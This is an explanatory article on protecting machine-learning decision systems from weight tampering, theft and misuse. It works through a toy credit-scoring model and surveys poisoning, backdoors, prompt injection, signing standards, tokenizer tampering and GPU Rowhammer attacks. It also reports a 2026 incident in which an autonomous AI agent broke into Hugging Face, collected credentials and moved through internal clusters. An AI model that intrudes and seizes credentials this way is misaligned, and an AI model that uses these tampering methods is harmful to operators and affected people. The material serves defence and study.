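# Protecting machine-learning decision systems against tampering with and misuse of the model

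## What a learned model is and how it can be manipulated

A learned model is a computer program whose behaviour depends mainly on numbers set by training, called weights, rather than on rules written by a programmer. Learned models are now used in many decisions about people. In *Accountable Algorithms*, the computer scientist Joshua Kroll writes that algorithms increasingly make decisions about credit eligibility, financial aid, which taxpayers to audit and which air travellers to select for extra searches.

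Anyone who can change a model's weights can change its decisions without changing the code, and an altered weight looks just like a legitimate one. Weights are also easy to copy, and a copy works as well as the original. Protecting a decision system that relies on a learned model therefore means protecting the weights against alteration, theft and unauthorised use, and often giving outsiders a way to check that the protection works.

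### A small credit-scoring model

A hypothetical lender decides on personal loans with logistic regression, one of the oldest and simplest kinds of learned model. The model uses four facts about each applicant: income, debt, missed payments and years at the current address. The lender's software first standardises each fact by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. If applicants have lived at their address for eight years on average, with a standard deviation of six, someone with five years gets the value (5 − 8) / 6 = −0.5.

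The model multiplies each standardised value by a weight, adds the results and adds one more learned number, the bias:

score = 0.8 × income − 1.0 × debt − 1.2 × missed payments + 0.4 × years at address + 0.2

The lender approves the loan when the score is at least 0. (Logistic regression can also turn the score into a probability of repayment, with 0 corresponding to 50%.) The bias is also learned, so for security purposes it counts as one of the weights.

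These numbers came from training. The lender started with records of past loans, each with the four facts and a label showing whether the borrower repaid. A training algorithm compared the model's predictions with the labels and adjusted the weights step by step to shrink the total error. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call this the training stage in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They separate it from the deployment stage, when the finished model makes predictions about new cases. Running the finished model on a case is called inference.

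Now consider an applicant with the values (0.5, 0.3, 0.2, −0.5), and suppose that someone has changed the last weight from 0.4 to 0.1.

| | Applicant's value | Approved weight | Contribution | Altered weight | Contribution |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| Income | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.40 | 0.8 | +0.40 |
| Debt | 0.3 | −1.0 | −0.30 | −1.0 | −0.30 |
| Missed payments | 0.2 | −1.2 | −0.24 | −1.2 | −0.24 |
| Years at address | −0.5 | 0.4 | −0.20 | 0.1 | −0.05 |
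| Bias | | 0.2 | +0.20 | 0.2 | +0.20 |
| **Score** | | | **−0.14** | | **+0.01** |

The approved model declines this applicant's loan, and the altered one approves it. The change also affects people the intruder may never have thought about. An applicant with income half a standard deviation below average, ordinary debt and payment history, and a long stay at one address (a value of 1.0) scores +0.2 under the approved weights and −0.1 under the altered ones, and so loses a loan with no way to find out why.

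A careful reader could spot a change to a model with only five numbers. Large neural networks have billions of weights, so nobody can vet one by reading it.

The model is one part of the decision system. Other software fetches the applicant's records, standardises them, compares the score with the threshold and sends the letter, and a loan officer may be able to overrule the result. Each of these parts can change the outcome without any change to the weights. If someone lowers the threshold to −0.2, the applicant above gets the loan. The applicant also gets it if someone changes the stored average for years at address from eight to five, because the applicant's standardised value then becomes 0 and the score becomes +0.06.

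### Where someone can touch the model

A person could tamper with the lender's model, or learn something from it, at eight points between the first loan record and the final letter.

| Point | What is exposed there | Who can reach it |
|--|--|--|
| Training data | Past loan records and their labels | Staff who prepare the data, outside data suppliers, borrowers and brokers who fill in the forms |
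| Training run | The training code, its settings, the weights as they form | Data scientists, authors of the code libraries, any contractor who does the training |
| Stored file | The finished weights | Engineers and administrators, anyone holding their stolen passwords |
| Loading | The machine that opens the file | Whoever made or last altered the file |
| Memory | The working copy of the weights | The machine's administrator, sometimes other programs on the same machine |
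| Chip | The arithmetic itself, and secret keys inside the hardware | The manufacturer, people with physical access |
| Serving software | Inputs, standardisation, threshold, output | Software engineers, the cloud company, suppliers of updates |
| Query interface | The model's answers | Applicants, brokers, competitors posing as applicants |

The lender's own staff appear in many of these rows because the people who maintain a model need access to it. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) includes insiders who corrupt datasets among its examples of adversaries, along with competitors who try to steal a model and criminals who exploit its interfaces. *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026), a survey of systems that spread learning over many machines, adds two targets, the communication links and the identity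 layer (the accounts and keys that determine who may do what). For the lender, these are mostly routes to the eight points. For example, a stolen administrator's password gives an attacker access to the stored file, the memory and the serving software.

Some items on the list happen before the model is approved and others after. Tampering with the training data or the training run happens before, so it shapes the model that gets approved. Vassilev and colleagues call it data poisoning when the attacker inserts or modifies training records, and model poisoning when the attacker controls the weights. In some cases the attacker can falsify the records but not the labels. A dishonest broker, for instance, may be able to fake addresses on application forms but not the lender's own records of who repaid. If enough false records break the link between a long stay at one address and repayment, honest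 training on that data might well produce 0.1 for the last weight. The lender would then test, approve and protect a poisoned model. Checks that compare the running model with the approved one cannot detect this, nor can they detect a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen signal is present in the input.

Loading differs from the other items in the list because the model file can endanger the machine. Some file formats can hold instructions as well as numbers, and the program that opens such a file may carry out the instructions. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports several vulnerabilities in features meant to prevent this: the safe mode of Keras, a popular library for building models, and the scanning of model files at Hugging Face, a site where developers share them. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*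 (2026) considers malicious files that act only after loading, during inference or further training on the user's machine. The lender's model is small enough to store as a plain list of five numbers, which contains nothing to execute. This is a fair argument for using plain formats wherever they suffice.

The serving software gets less attention than it should. According to *Targeted Manipulation* (2025), which deals with models of financial data, security research tends to focus on the model, and developers typically assume that the software around it is safe. An intruder who controls that software can alter inputs after they have passed every filter. This neglect may come partly from how the fields divide their work. Vassilev and colleagues cover attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning and leave attacks on the underlying platform to traditional cybersecurity, but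 the lender has to worry about both.

How exposed each point is depends on the deployment. *FRAME* (2025), a method for rating the risk of such attacks, includes questions about how easily an attacker can access the training data, how thoroughly the developers validate that data, how easily someone can manipulate inputs to the running model, and what feedback users receive. Feedback matters because a letter with the exact score reveals far more about the weights than one that says only "declined", and someone who collects enough exact scores can reconstruct the model (model extraction).

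### Altered models, altered inputs and honest errors

An applicant can change the lender's decision without altering any of the five numbers the lender chose for the model. If the applicant in the table claims eight years at the current address instead of five, the standardised value rises from −0.5 to 0, the score becomes +0.06 and the lender approves the loan.

In the more refined version of this, called an evasion attack, the attacker flips the model's prediction by making a small change to an input, often too small for a person to notice. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Vassilev and colleagues mention altered images that led vision systems to mistake stop signs for speed limit signs. Prompt injection is a related problem for models that take text. Someone places instructions in a document, and the model follows them as though they came from its operator. The lender's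 logistic regression accepts only four numbers, so prompt injection doesn't work on it. If the lender used a language model to read bank statements and fill in those numbers, prompt injection would become a risk.

The two kinds of manipulation call for different defences, and rerunning a past decision shows why. Suppose that the lender keeps a record of the inputs and the score for each application. If someone altered the weight, the record shows the true inputs and a score of +0.01, but the approved weights applied to those inputs give −0.14, and the mismatch exposes the tampering. If the applicant lied about the address, the record shows +0.06 and the approved weights also give +0.06. Only a check against the outside world, such as a look at the tenancy agreement, would catch the lie. Conversely, no amount of checking tenancy agreements would reveal a switched weight. (This assumes an honest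 record. An intruder who can rewrite the log as well can make the numbers agree.)

Seeing a model's weights can also help someone choose which inputs to falsify. An applicant who knows that missed payments count three times as much as years at address can tell which fact is most worth lying about. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and black-box if the attacker has little or none and may be able only to submit queries.

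A model can also be wrong without an attacker. The past loans may have come from one region and be a poor guide to lending in another. Conditions may also change. If people start moving house more often, a short stay at an address stops being a warning sign, and the weight of 0.4 becomes a mistake although nobody has changed it. Vassilev and colleagues leave such flaws out of their taxonomy, and protections against tampering do not address them either. Those protections can catch some accidents, however. If an engineer installs last year's weights by mistake, the model in use differs from the approved one, and a check that would detect an intruder's change would also detect this one.

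### What needs protecting, and for whom

A learned model has integrity if the model in use is unchanged from the one the lender approved, which can be checked by comparing the files. This follows general usage in security. One definition of integrity in NIST's online glossary is that data has not been altered in an unauthorised way since it was created, transmitted or stored. The lender can therefore retrain its model every year and approve new weights each time without loss of integrity. Vassilev and colleagues use the term more broadly, counting any attack that makes a system misperform to suit the attacker as an integrity violation. Their definition includes adversarial examples, which a comparison of files would not detect because the weights are intact.

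Confidentiality means that people without permission do not learn the model's weights or the data that go into it. NIST's *confidentiality* entry defines it similarly, in terms of sensitive information and unauthorised entities. Confidentiality can fail without a break-in. The textbook chapter *Security & Privacy* gives the example of a language model that has memorised parts of patients' conversations and repeats them to an ordinary user.

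Authorised use means that people run the model only for permitted purposes and on permitted data. A clerk who scores a neighbour out of curiosity violates this requirement, as does a partner company that licensed the model for car loans but uses it to screen tenants.

A system can have any of these properties without the others. If the lender printed its weights in a newspaper, everyone could confirm that they had not changed, and confidentiality would be gone. An encrypted file may keep its secret perfectly and still be the wrong file. The curious clerk uses a model that is both intact and secret. (Security engineers usually add availability, the property that the system answers when people need it. An attacker who knocks the lender's server offline harms that alone.)

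Different parties care most about different properties. *Trustworthy AI Inference Systems* (Cammarota, Schunter and colleagues, 2020) describes three parties in the simplest case: a customer who supplies the data, a service provider who owns the model, and an infrastructure provider such as a cloud company. The paper assumes that all three distrust each other, are possibly malicious, and may collude. Regulated decisions also involve someone whose job is to check them.

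- **The owner** is the lender, which paid for the data and the training. It fears theft, by the cloud company or by a competitor who sends in queries.
- **The operator** runs the model, and may be the lender itself or a cloud company. It wants to be able to show that it ran what it received, and it needs protection from a file that attacks its machines.
- **The affected person** is the applicant, who fears that the lender has secretly switched to a different model, perhaps for people like them. The applicant also wants the data on the form to stay private.
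- **The auditor** checks the lender on behalf of a regulator or the public, and fears being shown one model while the lender runs another.

These wishes conflict, because the simplest way to reassure the applicant and the auditor would be to publish the weights, which the owner wants to prevent. Kroll notes that the people affected by a decision can rarely see its full basis, since the algorithm, its inputs or its implementation may be secret, and that someone who suspects an error has little recourse. The applicant and the auditor also have a reason to distrust the lender itself, so a safeguard that depends on the lender's honesty gives them no assurance, even if it keeps intruders out.

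### Hashes, signatures and commitments

Three basic tools from cryptography go some way towards reconciling these interests.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. OpenMined's *Structured Transparency Continued*, an introduction to such tools, describes it as a way to turn any digital object into a single big number. The same file always gives the same number, whoever does the calculation, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. A simple sum would be a poor fingerprint. The lender's five numbers add up to −0.8. An intruder who changes the last weight from 0.4 to 0.1 lowers the sum to −1.1, but can raise the bias from 0.2 to 0.5 to restore it, so the altered model has the same fingerprint as the original. A cryptographic hash makes it infeasible to find any such compensating change.

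A hash is useful only to someone who has the correct one to compare it with, and an intruder who can replace the model file can often replace the hash stored beside it. A digital signature makes such a replacement detectable. The lender's head of risk signs the hash of the approved file with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature was made with that secret key for that hash. Someone who changes 0.4 to 0.1 gets a new hash and cannot sign it without the secret key. The signature shows who vouched for the file, but not whether the model is accurate or fair. It also does not stop the head of risk from signing two different models and showing the auditor only one.

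A commitment at least partly solves that last problem. It is a published value that fixes a secret without revealing it. The lender hashes its weights together with a long random number and publishes the result. Later it can give the auditor the weights and the random number, and the auditor repeats the calculation and compares the result with the published value. The lender cannot find other weights that fit the published value, so it cannot pass off different weights as the original ones, and outsiders cannot work out the weights from the value.

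The random number is essential for a model this small. If outsiders knew that each of the model's five numbers lay between −2.0 and 2.0, with one decimal place, they would have only 41⁵ possible models to check, about 116 million. Without the random number, an ordinary computer could hash all of them within minutes and see which one matched.

If the lender published its commitment before the applicant applied, it cannot have chosen those weights with that applicant in mind. But the applicant still has no evidence that the committed weights produced the score of −0.14, because the lender could commit to one model, reveal it to the auditor whenever asked, and run a different model on its server.

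## Confirming that the model file is the approved one

The lender's head of risk has approved five numbers, and a server is about to load a file that should contain them. The lender can use a hash and a digital signature to confirm that the file is the approved one, provided the hash and signature cover everything that affects the decision.

A signature on the weights alone does not protect the other files a model depends on. The lender keeps the averages, standard deviations and approval threshold in a settings file and the scoring code in another, and a change to either file can reverse a decision, as the altered average for years at address did. A language model also has a configuration file, which describes the layout of the network, and a tokenizer, a table that turns text into the numbers the model works with and turns the model's output back into text.

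### Signing and checking a model

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is a common standard for this, released in June 2025 by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a format that handles the whole package as one unit. For the lender, it works like this:

1. The signing program lists every file in the package: weights, settings and scoring code.
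2. It hashes each file and writes the hash beside the file's name. Engineers call the finished list a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with the head of risk's secret key. One signature is enough, because a change to any file changes its hash and so changes the manifest.
4. It saves the signature in a separate file, leaving the model untouched, and can also record the signature in a public log.
5. Before the server opens any of the files, a checking program hashes the server's copies, compares the results with the manifest, and verifies the signature. It also confirms that the signer was the head of risk.

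Checking who signed the model file matters because anyone can make a valid signature with their own key. The verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* therefore includes the expected signer's identity.

Sigstore, an open-source project, supplies the log and makes keys easier to manage. With its "keyless" option, the signer logs in with an ordinary account, the software creates a new key for that signing, and a certificate that expires within minutes ties the key to the account. OMS also works with a company's own long-lived keys.

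The log also helps against a head of risk who signs two models and shows the auditor only one. If the lender's servers accept only signatures that appear in the log, the auditor can find both. The lender can watch the log for signatures it never made. Outsiders could work out a model this small by guessing its weights and checking each guess against the published hash. To prevent this, the lender should either put a long random number in the weights file before hashing it, as in a cryptographic commitment, or use a private Sigstore log, which OMS permits.

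If every check passes, the lender knows that someone in control of the expected key or account signed the manifest, and that the files on the server are identical to those listed in it. The checks don't prove that the model is harmless, since someone can sign a bad model or one that already contains a backdoor. They also don't prove that this model is making the decisions, because a server can check one file and run another.

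### Who signs and who checks

The chip maker NVIDIA is the clearest example of a large publisher that signs its models. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has used OMS since March 2025 to sign all the models it publishes in its NGC Catalog. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) also lists Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, as having integrated the standard, but the security company HiddenLayer describes both NGC and Kaggle only as "actively adopting" it. The software is still young, and Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (October 2025) was still labelled "alpha", meaning an early version.

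These catalogues are small beside Hugging Face, which hosts nearly three million public model repositories according to the consultancy ControlPlane.

Users are responsible for checking the models they download. NVIDIA shows a "Signed" badge on its web pages, but users have to trust that it is accurate unless they download the signature and NVIDIA's certificate and run the verification tool. Under NVIDIA's instructions, users download the certificate from the catalogue's own servers, so an intruder who controlled those servers might replace the model, the signature and the certificate together. A careful user would keep a certificate obtained earlier, or compare the new one with a copy from somewhere else.

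There is some reason to doubt that many users check signatures. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) traced 16,977 models flagged as vulnerable and found references to them in 5,040 code repositories. Developers had put 657 of the flagged models (only 3.9%) into web applications on Hugging Face and had built 419 further models on 136 of the flagged models. The study did not measure signature checking, but these developers were using models that carry a published warning, and a missing signature is much easier to overlook.

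### Checking one piece of a very large model

Large models are often split into pieces called shards and spread over several machines. Having each machine fetch and hash the whole model just to check its own shard would be wasteful.

A Merkle tree, which is a tree of hashes of hashes, lets a machine check one shard of a model without holding the others. For a model with four shards, the signer hashes each shard to get A, B, C and D, then hashes A and B together to get AB, and C and D together to get CD. The signer then hashes AB and CD together to get a single value, the root, and signs it. A machine that holds only the third shard hashes it to get C, hashes C and D together to get CD, hashes AB and CD together, and compares the result with the signed root. To do this, it must be given the hashes D and AB.

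With four shards, a plain signed list of hashes would work just as well. The tree becomes useful when the pieces are small and numerous. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) uses blocks of 8,192 bytes. A 100 GB model has about 12 million of them, and a list of their 32-byte hashes would take about 390 MB. With a tree, checking any one block takes 24 extra hashes, or 768 bytes. Updates also take less work. If further training changes one block, the owner only has to recompute the hashes between that block and the root and sign the new root.

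Trees also make hashing faster. In a standard hash function, each step needs the result of the one before, so a file must be processed in order. The blocks of a tree can be hashed independently, so a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large models, can hash thousands of them at once. Sentry, which Gan and Ghodsi built at Purdue University, loads the model into the GPU's memory and hashes it there. This also suits newer systems that send data straight from storage to the GPU, bypassing the main processor (CPU), where the hashing would normally take place.

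The GPU scatters a model's layers across its memory. Gathering them into one block before hashing took as much extra memory as the model itself, 8.6 GB for the largest model tested. Hashing them in place took 54 MB extra and was usually faster. Sentry can also produce a separate hash for each layer, which would let an auditor confirm that further training changed only the intended layers.

That largest model was GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion weights. A CPU took up to 26 seconds to hash it, depending on the hash function, and Sentry was up to 269 times faster with SHA3. Modern CPUs have special instructions for the more common SHA-256, so the gain with that function was smaller, at most 30 times on the same GPU and 52 times on a data-centre GPU. The SHA-256 figures are more relevant to most users.

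Spoczynski and Melara (2025) of Intel Labs propose a similar design in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*. They claim that it cuts the time to verify a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds, and they also give a figure of less than a millisecond per gigabyte. The second figure can hold only for data already in the GPU's memory, because by their own figures the link from the computer's main memory carries 32 GB per second, or about 31 milliseconds per gigabyte. Gan and Ghodsi's measurements are firmer evidence.

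| Operation | Cost | Basis |
|--|--|--|
| Hashing on a CPU, slowest function | About 3 seconds per GB | Gan and Ghodsi: 26 seconds for 8.6 GB |
| Hashing on a CPU, SHA-256 | 0.36 to 0.72 seconds per GB | Spoczynski and Melara: estimate of 50 to 100 hours for 10,000 models of 50 GB |
| Hashing on a GPU, SHA3 | About 0.01 seconds per GB | Gan and Ghodsi: 269 times faster, assuming that the 26 seconds were for SHA3 |
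| Signing the result | About 0.009 seconds in total | Gan and Ghodsi, for a single hash |

Signing and checking take nearly the same time, since both consist almost entirely of hashing. One signed model in NVIDIA's catalogue, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1, is 131 GB. At these rates, a CPU would need between 47 seconds and six and a half minutes to check it. GPUs would need about a second and a half if the speed held at that size, though the model would have to be split between several of them. That is fast enough to repeat the check every time the model loads, which helps because people inside a company can change files long after the download. Gan and Ghodsi mention an intern at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, who sabotaged the company's internal models.

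### Valid signatures on the wrong model

Suppose the lender withdrew last year's weights after finding that they treated some applicants unfairly. The signature on those weights remains valid, because neither the file nor the key has changed. If an intruder restores the old package and its signature, it passes all the checks described so far. To prevent this, the server also has to check that the package is the current version. The head of risk could sign a short dated statement containing the current manifest's hash, and the server could reject any statement more than a day old. OMS reserves space for extra fields, but they were not yet supported when the standard was released. The server also needs a trustworthy clock to check the date, and Spoczynski and Melara list attacks on time sources among the ways to pass off an old signature as a new one.

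A stolen signing key is worse, because the thief can change 0.4 to 0.1 and sign the result, and the server will accept it. Once the lender finds out, it has to replace the key everywhere and work out which signatures to trust. Keyless signing leaves no long-lived key to steal, but someone who takes over the head of risk's account can sign in that person's name. The public log would record the signature, but someone would have to be watching the log to notice that the head of risk did not make it. Requiring two people to sign would make either attack harder. Spoczynski and Melara complain that most existing schemes assume a single trusted signer.

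If a signature covers only the model's weights, an attacker may be able to tamper with other files without having to forge it. *Tokenizer Tampering* (Divyanshu, 2026), a report from HiddenLayer, describes attacks that changed a single entry in the tokenizer file of Phi-4, a language model, and left the weights intact. In one demonstration, the user asked the model to list the files in a folder. The model chose the right command, but the altered tokenizer translated it into one that deleted a file. Other changes sent web requests through an attacker's server, or added a second, hidden command to every command the model gave.

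The attack works with three common model formats. One of them, GGUF, stores the table in the same file as the weights, so a hash of that file covers both. The other two store it in a separate file. Further training does not rebuild the table, so the change also passes into any model developed from the altered one. ControlPlane reports that there was no public scanner for such changes at the time of writing. OMS covers the tokenizer, and Divyanshu recommends signing the entire package. NVIDIA points out that software often loads the tokenizer from a copy on the user's own disk, where anyone with permission to write to that folder can alter it. A check at every load would catch alterations that a check at download would miss.

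Users also often run a version of a model that the original owner never signed. To save memory, they round the weights to fewer digits (quantization). *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) is about this gap between signed and quantized models. If the lender rounded its weights to the nearest half, 0.4 would become 0.5, and the new file would have a new hash that the old signature does not cover. Whoever did the rounding can sign the new file, but then users have to trust that person too. Otherwise, users have to repeat the rounding from the signed original and compare the results, which works only if the procedure gives exactly the same file every time.

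### Files that run code and files that change after the check

The order of verifying and loading matters most for file formats that can carry instructions, such as pickle, which is widely used. If a program loads a malicious pickle file before verifying it, an attacker may already control the machine by the time the check runs. Checking the signature first protects against strangers, but not against a malicious or careless signer.

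Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, stores only the numbers and a description of how they are arranged, so opening a file in this format does not run any code. It became Hugging Face's default in 2023, but *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of two million models on the site, found that only 6.6% of those released with weights used it. This figure counts models rather than downloads, so the format may be more common among the most popular models. Safetensors does not protect against altered numbers, and a package can still contain other files that include code. Scanning is an imperfect substitute for a safe format. Researchers at the security company F5, quoted in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, warn against treating a repository's scans as a guarantee.

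A model file can also change between being checked and being used. Spoczynski and Melara describe how an attacker could alter a model after the CPU has verified it but before the GPU runs it, and they argue for hashing on the GPU partly for this reason. Their own sample code leaves a similar gap because it opens the file to hash it, then opens it again from disk to load the model, so an intruder could swap the file in between. A safer program would hash and load the same bytes in memory. Even then, the check would not detect changes made to the weights in memory after loading.

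### "No evidence of tampering"

In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. It got in through a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the dataset-processing software, one of them in the handling of a configuration file. It then collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. Anyone who had downloaded a model from the site had reason to ask whether that model was still the one its owner had uploaded.

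Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company had "verified clean" its container images and published packages, which it builds and distributes itself. For the public models, datasets and web applications on its site, the company reported only that it had found "no evidence of tampering". It did not explain how it had looked, though it did describe using AI tools to analyse more than 17,000 events from the attacker's log.

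The second statement may well be true, but it is weaker than a signature check. It depends on how complete the logs were and how thoroughly the company searched them, and users cannot repeat the search. It also comes from the organisation that the intruder had just broken into. If the model's owner signed the model and kept the signing key outside Hugging Face, users could check the copies on their own disks without relying on the company, including copies downloaded during the weekend of the attack. HiddenLayer later analysed files that the agent had left in public repositories on the site. The agent could therefore write to public parts of the site, although this does not mean that it altered anyone else's model.

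### Provenance before behaviour

Three months later, Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint guidance for companies that run open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Scovetta (2026) introduced it for Microsoft in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. Help Net Security quotes the guidance's advice to "establish provenance before behavior", which means that a company should use signatures to confirm that it has the file the developer published before testing what the model does.

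The reason is that tests show how a file behaves but not which file it is. If the lender tested the altered model on a sample of past applicants, everyone far from the threshold would get the same decision as before, so the model might easily pass. Someone who had hidden a backdoor would try to keep ordinary tests from triggering it. Test results are also of little use if nobody can show that the tested file is the one in service. The advice works only if the publisher is trustworthy, since a signature would still confirm the origin of a model that its own developer had corrupted.

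Most later work has focused on how models behave. In December 2026, NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, a set of tools developed with Microsoft and other partners. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*, the partners' contributions mainly concern evaluating models, refining them after training, and detecting and reducing risks.

Under the guidance, companies should record integrity as an open risk for models that come without a signature. A company can also hash the package on the day it arrives and sign the hash with its own key. This doesn't establish where the model came from, but it lets the company detect any later change to the files.

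## Keeping the weights intact in memory

A hash check at loading verifies the model file only at that moment. The server then copies the weights into memory and uses that copy for every decision, perhaps for weeks. If someone changes the copy, the signed file on disk still passes every check, but applicants get decisions from a different model.

An intruder can change the copy of the weights in memory by using a program or device that can write to it. An intruder without such access may still be able to change some of the stored bits by disturbing the memory chips. Researchers have studied this second method on ordinary computers since 2014, and in 2025 they showed that it also works on a GPU's memory.

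### What one flipped bit does to a weight

Many models store their weights in 16-bit floating point (FP16), a binary version of scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, five bits hold an exponent that sets the rough size of the number, and ten bits hold a fraction that sets its exact value:

weight = ± (1 + fraction / 1024) × 2^(exponent − 15)

For the lender's weight of 0.4, the exponent is 13 (01101 in binary) and the fraction is 614. This gives 1.5996 × 2⁻², or 0.3999, which is as close as FP16 can get to 0.4. The effect of a bit flip depends on which of the sixteen bits it hits. Here is what four different flips would do to the applicant with five years at the current address, whom the approved model declines:

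| Bit flipped | Weight for years at address | Applicant's score | Decision |
|--|--|--|--|
| None | 0.3999 | −0.14 | Declined |
| Last fraction bit | 0.4001 | −0.14 | Declined |
| Third exponent bit | 0.025 | +0.05 | Approved |
| Sign bit | −0.3999 | +0.26 | Approved |
| Top exponent bit | 26,208 | −13,104 | Declined |

Flipping the top exponent bit of the weight for years at address adds 16 to the exponent, which multiplies the weight by 65,536. Someone who has lived at an address one day longer than the eight-year average then gains about 12 points, more than the other facts can normally outweigh, so the lender would approve nearly everyone above the average and decline nearly everyone below it. The same flip in the weight for missed payments, −1.2, produces a pattern that FP16 reserves for invalid results, which makes every score invalid. In most programming languages, an invalid score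 fails the test "at least 0", so the lender would decline everybody.

The lender would probably notice either failure within a day. The flip in the third exponent bit is much harder to spot, because the model merely starts to ignore one of its four facts. (Turning 0.4 into 0.1, the change an intruder made in the original example, takes two flips, in the third and fourth exponent bits.)

### Rowhammer

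Computer memory holds each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells sit in rows. When a program reads some data, the chip activates the whole row that holds it, which drains a little charge from the neighbouring rows. The chip refreshes the charge in every row many times a second, so the loss is normally harmless. But a program that activates one row thousands of times between refreshes can drain a neighbouring cell far enough to flip its bit. This is called Rowhammer. The program never reads or writes the neighbouring row, so the usual rules about which program may use which memory don't stop it.

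An attacker can flip only certain bits, because each chip has its own weak cells and a given cell tends to flip in only one direction. The attacker has to find a weak cell and get the victim's data stored in it. Memory makers have also added a defence that detects heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours early. It can track only a limited number of rows at a time, and attackers get past it by overloading it with decoy rows.

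*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reported the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card. The attack flipped eight bits across four banks (blocks of memory rows) on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory. Each flip needed at least 12,300 activations of a nearby row between refreshes.

In tests on five well-known image-recognition models (AlexNet, VGG16, ResNet50, DenseNet161 and InceptionV3), flipping the top exponent bit of a single weight cut accuracy from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%, which is no better than guessing among the models' 1,000 categories. The attacker and the victim took turns on the same GPU, and the attacker steered the victim's weights onto a weak memory cell. These are the worst results from 50 attempts per model, which took about half an hour, but eight attempts were enough to destroy over 99% of the accuracy on average.

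Two of the four flips that Lin and colleagues used hit the top exponent bit and caused the damage. The other two hit the fraction and changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The attack also did little damage to models with 32-bit weights, because none of the eight weak cells lined up with their top exponent bit. The researchers thought a longer search would probably find one that did.

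### From damaged weights to control of the machine

In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) went further on the same card by attacking the GPU's page tables, which record which part of the memory each program may use. By flipping a bit in the records for their own program, they gained read and write access to all of the GPU's memory. An attacker with that access no longer depends on weak cells and could write 0.1 over the lender's 0.4.

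Without changing the weights, the researchers cut accuracy from as much as 80% to 0% by altering one branch instruction in cuBLAS, an NVIDIA library that does the arithmetic for many models. They also copied a language model's weights out of memory and took over the host computer by exploiting flaws in NVIDIA's driver. According to University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability*, the whole attack takes less than 20 seconds.

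GPUHammer and GPUBreach both require the card's error-correcting memory (ECC) to be off. With ECC on, the A6000 stores one extra byte of check bits for every 16 bytes of data, which hold eight FP16 weights. The check bits let the GPU repair one flipped bit in each group and detect two. If three bits flip, the pattern can look like a single error somewhere else, and the GPU then changes the wrong bit and continues running. Because GPUHammer produced only isolated flips, NVIDIA advised customers in July 2025 to turn ECC on.

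In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) showed that an attack producing far more flips can succeed despite that advice. With ECC off, they counted about 114,000 flips per gigabyte on the A6000, against 16 for GPUHammer. At that density, two or three flips sometimes fall within the same 16 bytes. When they hammered four of the card's banks with ECC on, they recorded 94 errors that the GPU could detect but not repair, and one three-bit error that it mishandled without warning.

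A detected error kills every program on the card and forces a reset. The researchers could cause about one an hour, a serious problem for any system that must stay up. The GPU also keeps using the corrupted data for about 10 milliseconds before the driver stops it. That was long enough for the researchers to take over the host computer when the IOMMU, hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach, was off. The silent three-bit error let them take over the host even with the IOMMU on. They needed about four days to find usable errors and less than two minutes for the final step of gaining control of memory.

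Corrupting a chosen weight on a card with ECC is still hard. Days of hammering produced one silent error in four banks, and that error is unlikely to fall on a particular weight, such as the one for years at address. The danger is that an attacker could take over the machine and then write whatever weights they like.

### Which chips the attacks have reached

| Card | Memory type | Result |
|--|--|--|
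| RTX A6000 | GDDR6 | Flips in all three studies; GPUThor also succeeded with ECC on |
| RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 | GDDR6 | GPUThor found about 73,000 to 378,000 flips per GB with ECC off |
| RTX 3080 | GDDR6, according to the GPUHammer paper | No flips in GPUHammer |
| A100 | HBM2e | No flips in GPUHammer |
| Other cards in the GPUThor tests | HBM, GDDR6X, newer GDDR6 cards | No flips |

The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the attack beat ECC on all four RTX A-series cards. The GPUThor paper claims this only for the A6000. The researchers rented the other three cards from a cloud company that didn't let them turn ECC on. But with ECC off, the A5000 produced two three-bit errors of the kind that ECC would miss.

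The data-centre chips behind the largest models, such as the A100 and H100, use high-bandwidth memory (HBM). None of the three studies flipped a bit in HBM, which is encouraging but far from proof that it is safe. On the GPUHammer website, Lin and colleagues note that the H100 has error correction inside its memory chips, which probably hides single flips, but that future attacks that flip several bits at once might get past it. They also tested few cards, because GPU memory is soldered in place and a card can cost thousands of dollars. In GPUThor, Lin and colleagues argue that three-bit errors would also defeat the ECC on the A100 and later server chips, but an attacker would first have to produce such errors there.

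Owners of other GDDR6 cards cannot be sure whether their cards are vulnerable. OSG (2026), which coordinates a shared pool of research computers, noted in a security notice about GPUThor that the pool had included two such models, the A10 and the RTX 2080 Ti. NVIDIA has not confirmed that either is vulnerable.

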